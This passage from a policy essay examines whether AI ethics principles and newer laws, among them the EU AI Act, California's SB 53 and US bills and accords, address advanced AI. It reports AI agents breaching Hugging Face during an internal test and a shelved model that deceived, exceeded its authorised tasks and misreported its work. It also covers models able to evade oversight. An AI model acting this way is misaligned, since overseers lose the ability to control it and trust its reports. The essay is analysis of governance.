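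A legislature can regulate both kinds of system, but the regulator will then have to divide its staff between a few frontier developers and thousands of banks, employers and police forces. Money for technical work also has to be divided. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and abuse from training data, which might be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but nearly useless to someone worried about a machine that seeks power.

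Sets of principles seldom have to choose between present harms and future risks, because they don't assign inspectors or money. Their main limit is length, and even the short Asilomar list had room for both concerns. The OpenAI Charter, which contains almost nothing on present systems, is closer to what ethicists fear, that attention to future risks will displace attention to present harms.

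## Have principles that mention advanced AI changed what developers do?

Principles that mention advanced AI have had little visible effect on how developers train and release their models. Their clearest effect came indirectly, when Delaware's attorney general made the OpenAI Charter part of the conditions for letting the company restructure. Critics who want principles to cover superintelligence usually assume that this would change how developers behave, but there is little evidence that it would.

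### The evidence on principles in general

The most direct test concerns an ordinary code of conduct for software developers, the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body. The ACM had recently updated the code for the first time since 1992. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers how they would respond to 11 short scenarios. They told some participants to consider the code, and found no significant difference between those participants' answers and a control group's. Murphy-Hill still thought it "admirable" of the ACM to maintain a code, but wondered what else the profession could do (NC State, 2018).

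A sample of 168 people could miss a small effect, and reading a code once before answering hypothetical questions isn't much like working under it for years. The experiment also tests only whether a text changes an individual's choices. Executives and investors, not individual engineers, decide whether a company races its rivals to superintelligence.

Mittelstadt gives four reasons to expect less from principles in AI than in medicine. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a fiduciary duty to put patients' interests first, while companies and their employees owe that duty mainly to shareholders. Doctors also have a long professional history with well-defined norms, proven ways of turning principles into daily practice, and legal and professional bodies that hold them to account. The lack of proven methods for putting principles into practice is even more serious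 for advanced AI. Mittelstadt would still count principles as a success if they led to regulation with clear duties towards users.

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, is harsher and calls AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. They are meaningless because a company can define "sustainability" or "justice" to suit its products, isolated because the industry and its training courses largely ignore ethics, and toothless because there is no penalty for breaking them. Munn cites the ACM experiment and interviews at five companies developing AI. Everyone interviewed agreed that ethics was important but said their development practices did not take it into account. Munn concludes that principles are a "dangerous distraction" from better uses of money and people.

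This evidence shows that principles seldom change engineers' daily work, but not that they are useless. Munn recommends auditing as one alternative, and an auditor needs a standard. If a bank's software rejects 40% of black applicants and 25% of equally creditworthy white ones, the auditor can measure the gap, but somebody must already have decided that such a gap is wrong. Munn also approves of following ethics quickly with legislation, and legislators need some agreement on what to protect. The argument about distraction, like the ethicists' argument against discussing superintelligence, assumes a fixed supply of money and attention.

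### Asilomar and the race

Under the fifth Asilomar principle, teams developing AI should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety. The signatories included Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, but Anthropic did not exist yet.

Developers' behaviour since then looks very much like a race. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that generative AI might not have taken off so quickly without the two companies' rivalry, and Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames their split for a "race-like dynamic". Fast competition doesn't breach principle 5 if nobody neglects safety. But OpenAI's 2025 safety framework is harder to reconcile with that principle. It says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements",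 as Fortune (2025) reported. One company's corner-cutting could then give another a reason to lower its own safety requirements.

The record on cooperation is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) adds that the deal collapsed at the contracts stage. But in September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks to "prioritize safety" (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*).

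Principle 5 of the 2017 list calls for this kind of cooperation, but it probably did not cause it. A more likely cause is a security breach in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The cooperation began in the weeks that followed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the breach the first he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

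In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if neither does. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 2 if neither does, while a company that races alone gains 4 and leaves its rival with 1. A company gains more by racing whether its rival slows down (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1), so both race and gain 2. Signing a principle doesn't change these gains unless a company that breaks it would lose customers or staff, or be sued.

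Companies sometimes slow down even when their competitors don't. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some model work days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so the pause may have been costly, though it may also have reassured investors.

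Competition law can make cooperation riskier still. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that some safety discussions between companies would need a narrow exemption from it, and Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for one. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The complaint relies almost entirely on the executives' public statements and doesn't allege that their safety concerns are fake (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Sharing safety standards is different from agreeing on a speed of development, and the suit may fail, but a company can't defend itself in court by saying that it followed principle 5.

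### Asilomar and self-improving AI

It is harder to say whether anyone has broken the Asilomar clause on self-improving AI, since the drafters never defined the "strict" measures it requires. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes that AI systems are not yet improving themselves without people, and that OpenAI should not pursue this until it is safe. He also says OpenAI aims to build automated AI researchers that work under human supervision. Such researchers could help design their own successors, so the clause arguably applies to them already.

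OpenAI's measures for its Astra model seem fairly strict. They include monitoring everything the model does, as well as its written reasoning, and testing its alignment before wider use inside the company. Its earlier measures were not strict, since OpenAI took a week to discover the attack on Hugging Face, according to Fortune (2026). Afterwards it stopped training new models for two weeks while it improved its monitoring and isolated its test environments. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

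Developers might have been more reckless without the Asilomar list, but nobody can observe what they would have done. It would be a good sign of influence if a company cited the list when making an expensive decision. Lehane cites OpenAI's own safety framework when he explains why the company slows or stops work.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

The Charter is a better test than the Asilomar list because in it OpenAI made a promise about its own conduct. It said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to AGI and would assist that project instead. OpenAI has never announced that it was acting on this promise.

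By late 2026, one could argue from the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 that Anthropic had met the Charter's two-year trigger. But an AI that replaces AI researchers might not meet the Charter's definition of AGI, which covers most paid work. OpenAI can also deny that Anthropic is ahead or safety-conscious enough. Because there is no outside judge, OpenAI could compete until AGI arrives and still claim it had kept its commitment.

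The promise has had a complicated history since OpenAI restructured:

| Date | What happened to the promise |
|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI published it in the Charter |
| October 2025 | OpenAI restructured, after Delaware required its new for-profit corporation to use the Charter's principles |
| April 2026 | Altman published five new principles that leave it out |
| June 2026 | OpenAI described its work as guided by the five new principles, while the Charter remained on its website |

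Publishing a second list of principles doesn't repeal OpenAI's Charter, so Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, goes too far in concluding that OpenAI will no longer step aside. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* lists the Charter's principles among the conditions of the restructuring. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the original restructuring plan, lists the promise to step aside as preserved "along with rest of the OpenAI Charter". OpenAI may therefore not be free to drop that promise quietly.

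OpenAI has certainly stopped emphasising the Charter's promise to stop competing. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but doesn't explain why the old promise is missing. He instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is broader than the Charter in one way, since OpenAI might hold back even when it is in the lead. But unlike the Charter, it doesn't require OpenAI to give up anything in particular.

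Another commitment that depended on AGI has gone. For years, under its contract with OpenAI, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) found that this clause appeared to end on 27 April, the day after Altman published the new principles. A contract is normally much harder to escape than a principle, but the parties can change it whenever they both want to.

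### How principles can matter indirectly

OpenAI's restructuring is the best evidence that principles can do more than Munn allows. In April 2025 the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025) accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quoted Altman's earlier statements and OpenAI's founding documents to argue against the restructuring. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, helped organise the campaign, so both outsiders and former staff appealed to those earlier texts as a standard.

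The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), obliges directors to consider only OpenAI's mission in decisions about safety and security. The Charter had already declared that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but nobody outside the company had an obvious way to enforce this. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, the attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI doesn't meet the conditions. The directors' obligation comes close to the kind of duty that Mittelstadt found missing in AI development.

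Most principle sets could not have this effect. The attorneys general had power over OpenAI because it was a charity and they enforce charity law. Its critics also relied heavily on its legally stated purpose, which is different from a list of values. If Google abandoned a clause in its principles, its critics could embarrass the company but would have no similar law to use.

Principles can also supply wording for laws, which then change what companies write. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models (OpenAI, 2026). This influence on documents may or may not reach the people training the models.

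Principles could also influence developers in a third way, through company safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities, set thresholds and specify the safeguards each threshold requires. OpenAI committed in its Charter to doing the research needed to make AGI safe, and its 2023 Preparedness Framework looks like a more practical version of that commitment. It is plausible but unproven that the Charter led to the framework, because a company worried about hackers, lawsuits or regulators might have written one anyway.

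The framework has affected at least one product. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, so it expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI also admitted the original framework was obsolete for models that can hack autonomously. Yet OpenAI had written it less than three years earlier with dangerous models in mind.

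### The model that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed the company's internal standards for safety and alignment, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and build it into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the shelved model was less lazy than before but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what work it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive than its predecessor. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that it would exceed its instructions without checking back. A bank could hardly trust such a model with its lending, since it might change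 interest rates without permission and then give its manager an inaccurate report.

The decision was probably expensive, and it came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided what counted as a failure, and it had commercial reasons to be careful so soon after the Hugging Face attack. The standard is also less strict than it may appear, since OpenAI had warned that Astra, the flagship GPT-6 model, could itself sometimes evade human oversight. Customers soon had a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, which was available by mid-November.

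A release standard of this kind works differently from an ethics principle, as a comparison with the Asilomar clause on self-improving AI shows.

| | Asilomar clause | OpenAI's release standard |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Unspecified | OpenAI |
| What they check | Whether safety measures are "strict" | How one particular model behaves in tests |
| What happens after a failure | Unspecified | The company doesn't release the model |
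| Who can relax it | Each developer, by reading "strict" loosely | OpenAI, by changing the standard |
| Whom it covers | Every developer | One company |

OpenAI's release standard worked because someone had to decide by a set date and had test results to base the decision on. Adding the word "superintelligence" to a set of principles provides no decision-maker, deadline or test results. However, OpenAI's standard doesn't apply to a rival that releases a similar model, so an ethics principle is still useful as a shared expectation that regulators or other companies can turn into tests.

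A release standard also comes too late for dangers that arise during development. Jain said that OpenAI wants internal development to be safe too, but described the bar as "extremely high" for models that it ships to users. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, and one of the OpenAI models behind them was unreleased.

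## Do revised principles and newer laws cover advanced AI?

Newer laws cover some of the dangers of advanced AI, usually without mentioning it by name. The EU and California both have binding rules for developers of the largest general-purpose models, and both sets of rules cover the risk of a model escaping human control. The texts that mention superintelligence are mostly petitions, bills that have not passed and a voluntary accord. Revised principles have changed less than the law.

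### Revised principles

The OECD amended its 2019 principles in May 2024, mainly in response to general-purpose and generative AI. It added a safety clause more definite than anything in the 2019 text. The OECD explains that there should be robust mechanisms to "override, repair, and/or decommission" a system safely if it risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour".

The amended principle is weaker than this summary, because it calls for such mechanisms only "as appropriate". For loan-scoring software, the clause requires very little, because a manager can turn the program off and have staff read the applications. For an AI agent that runs all the bank's lending, perhaps nobody would know how to comply, and the clause doesn't specify whether the bank may use the agent in the meantime.

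The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* reports that 47 jurisdictions endorse the principles, and *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation* notes that the principles are not legally binding. The OECD amended them about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT. That is quick for dozens of governments and supports the drafters who said they could update their principles later, but it is slow compared with the models, which changed several times in those months.

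The OECD went further in a policy paper on future AI risks, which White & Case's *AI Watch* dates to November 2024. Its ten priority risks include harm from inadequate methods of aligning AI with what people want, and competitive races that leave too little investment in safety. Both are standard concerns about advanced AI. But the paper is advice and creates no new commitments for the governments that endorse the principles.

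UNESCO did not revise its 2021 recommendation when the OECD revised its principles. The recommendation already states that people may hand over control only in limited contexts, that the decision to do so remains theirs, and that life-and-death decisions should generally not be left to AI. These provisions apply to superhuman systems as much as to hospital scheduling software. Zheng's complaint that UNESCO gives little guidance on how to carry out human oversight still stands.

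Revision can also remove commitments. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 promise not to pursue certain applications, including weapons and surveillance that violates accepted norms. The new principles promise "appropriate" human oversight. Google's rules on advanced AI are in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Framework, which since September 2025 has covered models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. A reviewer who read only the principles would wrongly conclude that Google had ignored the subject. Counts of principle sets may increasingly miss relevant text for this reason.

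China's AI Safety Governance Framework is more explicit about advanced AI than the OECD's principles. The first edition, from 2024, warns that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from people. Version 2.0, from September 2025, adds a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. The framework comes from a national standards committee and isn't law, but it can shape the technical standards that Chinese companies have to follow.

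### Declarations between states

In November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit. They agreed that the most capable general-purpose models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control. The declaration doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and contains no duties beyond further cooperation, but it gave governments an agreed statement that the danger was real, five years after the EU expert group failed to agree on one.

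The summit in Seoul in May 2024 produced the most specific text of the series. Governments said that a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission, could pose a severe risk. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised to publish thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. This resembles the burden of proof that most principle sets lack. However, each company sets its own thresholds, judges whether it has crossed them, and faces no penalty for judging badly.

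The declaration from the Paris summit of February 2025 focused on inclusive and sustainable AI, and safety researchers criticised it for almost entirely omitting severe risks. The first full *International AI Safety Report*, written for the summit, covered these risks, but the governments put very little of its content into the declaration. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Britain and the United States refused to sign, though not because they wanted more about superintelligence.

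India hosted the next summit in February 2026 on the theme of impact, emphasizing development and access. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a general shift at such meetings from safety and governance towards "sovereignty, investment, and adoption". A country where many people lack access to good AI tools has a reasonable case for that agenda. Still, the declarations covered loss of control less as models became more capable, while drafters who planned to wait would have expected the opposite.

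### How the EU's AI Act came to cover general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with rules that depended on a system's intended use. The proposal would ban some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It would classify others, including credit scoring, as high-risk and require testing, records and human oversight. A bank's loan software fits this scheme well because its purpose is clear.

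A general-purpose model has no single intended use. Under the EU's 2021 draft law, a company could have sold such a model without deciding what it was for. Most of the duties could then have fallen on, for example, a bank that turned the model into a loan adviser but couldn't see how it worked. The EU changed the draft after ChatGPT was released.

CSIS says the EU "scrambled" to cover advanced AI, which seems fair because in November 2023, with negotiations almost over, France, Germany and Italy were still arguing for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on the models themselves. The compromise reached that December gave every developer of a general-purpose model some duties and added stricter ones for models with "systemic risk".

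This history supports both sides of the wider argument. A text designed around narrow systems failed as soon as chatbots became popular, before anyone had built a superhuman machine. But legislators fixed it in about a year. The timing was lucky because the law was still a draft, and amending an EU law already in force usually takes longer.

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and significantly affects the EU market, because the model has wide reach or could harm health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no upper limit on capability, so it includes human-level and superhuman AI if they are general-purpose models, as well as many models well short of either.

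### The computing threshold

The law presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities behind systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training text

where parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and a unit of text is roughly a word or part of one. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion units would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the line. Doubling the text gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ and puts it over. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 29 days.

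This measure is useful mainly because developers can estimate it before training starts, when no one can test what the model will be able to do. But it measures the computing power used in training rather than the model's abilities. Better methods can produce the same abilities with less computing power, and a developer can improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer on each question. The threshold also doesn't distinguish models that are merely large from those that could outwit their supervisors. The Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, and a developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no such risk.

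Developers of models above the threshold must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but models already on sale before then have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

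### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The Act's duties are general, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 specifies them in more detail. Signatories must always consider four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists deception, self-replication, self-improvement and resistance to changed goals as possible sources.

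These are the subjects that the IEEE committee wrote about in 2016 and the EU expert group reduced to a footnote in 2019. The Code is also much more precise than either about who has to act. The developer must define levels of risk in advance, test the model against them, usually with outside evaluators, and go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. The developer must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. This deadline is useful only if developers notice breaches promptly, and OpenAI did not in the Hugging Face case.

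Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that refuses must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. A larger weakness is that the developer first judges which risks are acceptable. The Commission can dispute that judgement, but it has far fewer people who understand the models than the companies do.

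The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Code partly offsets this exemption by having signatories assess risks throughout a model's life, but a company could use a powerful model internally for months with no plan to sell it.

### State laws in America

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed an earlier bill on catastrophic risks. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the controversy over that earlier bill is part of the reason newer proposals in California, New York and Michigan focused more on transparency and less on liability. SB 53 drew on advice from an expert group that Newsom had convened, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

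The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The listed causes of such events include a model evading the control of its developer or user. Developers must also summarize for the state the risks of using their models internally.

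California's definition of a "critical safety incident" is unusually close to what safety researchers worry about. It covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has a similar provision. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, left deception out of its definition, though unlike the state laws it did not require an incident to have caused actual harm.

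Under a transparency law, a developer could still publish a framework admitting that it has no reliable way to control its next model, and then train the model anyway. The publicity or the risk of being sued after an accident might deter it. A fine probably would not, since the maximum in California is $1 million per violation.

### Licensing by another name

The federal government has no comparable statute, but in 2026 it began to influence which models Americans could use. President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order called for a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their most advanced models before release, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

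Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. The public got them back on 1 July. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited for approval before a general launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, because a company that has watched a rival lose its products is unlikely to treat a request as optional.

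The government finished the framework in August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out in October that outsiders could not tell which models it covers. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two sources are not independent, and the think tank often opposes the administration. But the withdrawal of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's own statement about its limited launch are public, and they make the description of licensing convincing.

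This arrangement is a strange response to the criticism of AI principles. It has affected advanced models more than any set of principles has, because it delayed real products. But outsiders cannot check whether it covers loss of control or only hacking, the concern that prompted it, whereas anyone can read a voluntary principle, even though no one has to follow it. The arrangement also depends on the wishes of one administration.

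### An accord about "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it includes internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) also describes protections against AI getting into systems it shouldn't, and a planned ten-person board to oversee safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

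*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that the companies and the government's task force agreed on 3 December to deadlines for four of the accord's goals, though it still describes the accord as nonbinding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. A named company with a deadline is easier to hold accountable than the unspecified reader of the Asilomar principles, but it is unclear whether the auditors can stop anything.

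Trump also told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" where they used to say "artificial intelligence". If they obey, a federal guide to loan-scoring software could use the term "super intelligence" throughout. Keyword counts like the one by Zeng and colleagues would then show a sharp rise in attention to advanced AI, even though the requirements for handling it had not changed.

### The bills before Congress

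Congress has many proposals on advanced AI but has not passed a law. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced one bill in July 2026. By mid-September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported three more proposals: a "kill switch" bill, a separate safety bill from Senator Josh Hawley and a ban on superintelligence. No vote was scheduled on any of them.

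The three most developed proposals share a design. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Who tests the models | Distinctive provision |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
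| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval needed before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act bears most directly on advanced AI. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the draft, evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, which would close much of the gap in the EU's law. The regulator could also require a company to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to keep the growth of its models' capabilities within set bounds. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow the regulator to ban fully automated AI research. The bill is the first they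 know of that would give somebody the power to define the "strict" measures that the Asilomar clause on self-improving AI called for in 2017.

The bill's weakness is its schedule. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, which means July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. That would be too late if the AI Futures Project is right about the pace of progress, but soon enough if Erdil is right.

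### Proposals to prohibit

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and tens of thousands of others signed it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*).

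Unlike most sets of principles, the statement places the burden of proof on the people who want to build superintelligence. It leaves open who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, which matters a great deal in such a divided field. It also leaves open where the prohibition begins. Nobody can be sure in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence, so a regulator would need to forbid something measurable that comes earlier, such as training above a certain amount of computing power or letting AI run AI research unsupervised. Such a rule would also stop some work that would never have led to superintelligence.

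The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, with effective enforcement. Its examples include AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, AI that passes for human, and systems that copy themselves or that people can't shut down. More than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates, and over 70 organisations backed the call.

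Several of these resemble the red lines that the EU expert group deleted in 2019, but the campaign lists them alongside loss of control. This makes it easier for people worried about present harms and people worried about advanced AI to sign the same text. A ban on uncontrolled self-replication is easier to apply than a ban on superintelligence, since a laboratory can test whether a model copies itself without deciding how intelligent it is. No AI summit declaration comes close to the enforceable agreement the campaign wants, and the campaign's deadline is weeks away.

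### Which part of the criticism remains

The table applies three tests to the main texts: their wording on advanced AI, their most specific demand, and whether anyone has to comply.

| Text | Wording on advanced AI | Most specific demand | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles (2024) | "Undesired behaviour" | Ways to override, repair or decommission systems | No |
| China's framework 2.0 (2025) | Loss of control | Prevent it | No |
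| Seoul company commitments (2024) | Severe risks | No model above the company's own risk threshold | No |
| EU AI Act and Code (2024–25) | Loss of control, self-improvement | Assess the risk and proceed only if it is acceptable | The Act is, the Code isn't |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Models that evade control or deceive developers | Publish a framework and report incidents | Yes |
| White House accord (2026) | "Super intelligence" | Hire outside auditors by 31 December | No |
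| SAFE AI Act (2026 draft) | Growth in capabilities, human oversight | Obey limits set by a regulator | Not law |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Superintelligence | Don't build it yet | No |

EU and California law now covers advanced AI, so the criticism that official texts overlook it no longer applies there. Both regulate models that might evade control, whatever their general level of intelligence, without relying on the terms "AGI" or "superintelligence". This approach also avoids the dispute over whether today's chatbots count as human-level.

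The criticism still applies to most of the principle sets themselves. The OECD's off-switch clause is an improvement, but the hundreds of documents published during the boom of 2017 to 2019 were mostly one-offs, and many of the people who wrote them have no reason to revise them.

The harder part of the criticism was that nobody had settled what developers may do while no one knows how to control a system more capable than its supervisors. Current binding rules resolve this only in part. California requires developers to describe their methods, but doesn't require the methods to work. In the EU, a regulator can challenge a developer's view of what risk is acceptable, though usually after the developer has built the model. No legislature has passed the proposals that would have someone other than the developer make that decision before the model is built, such as the SAFE AI Act and the prohibition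 on superintelligence.
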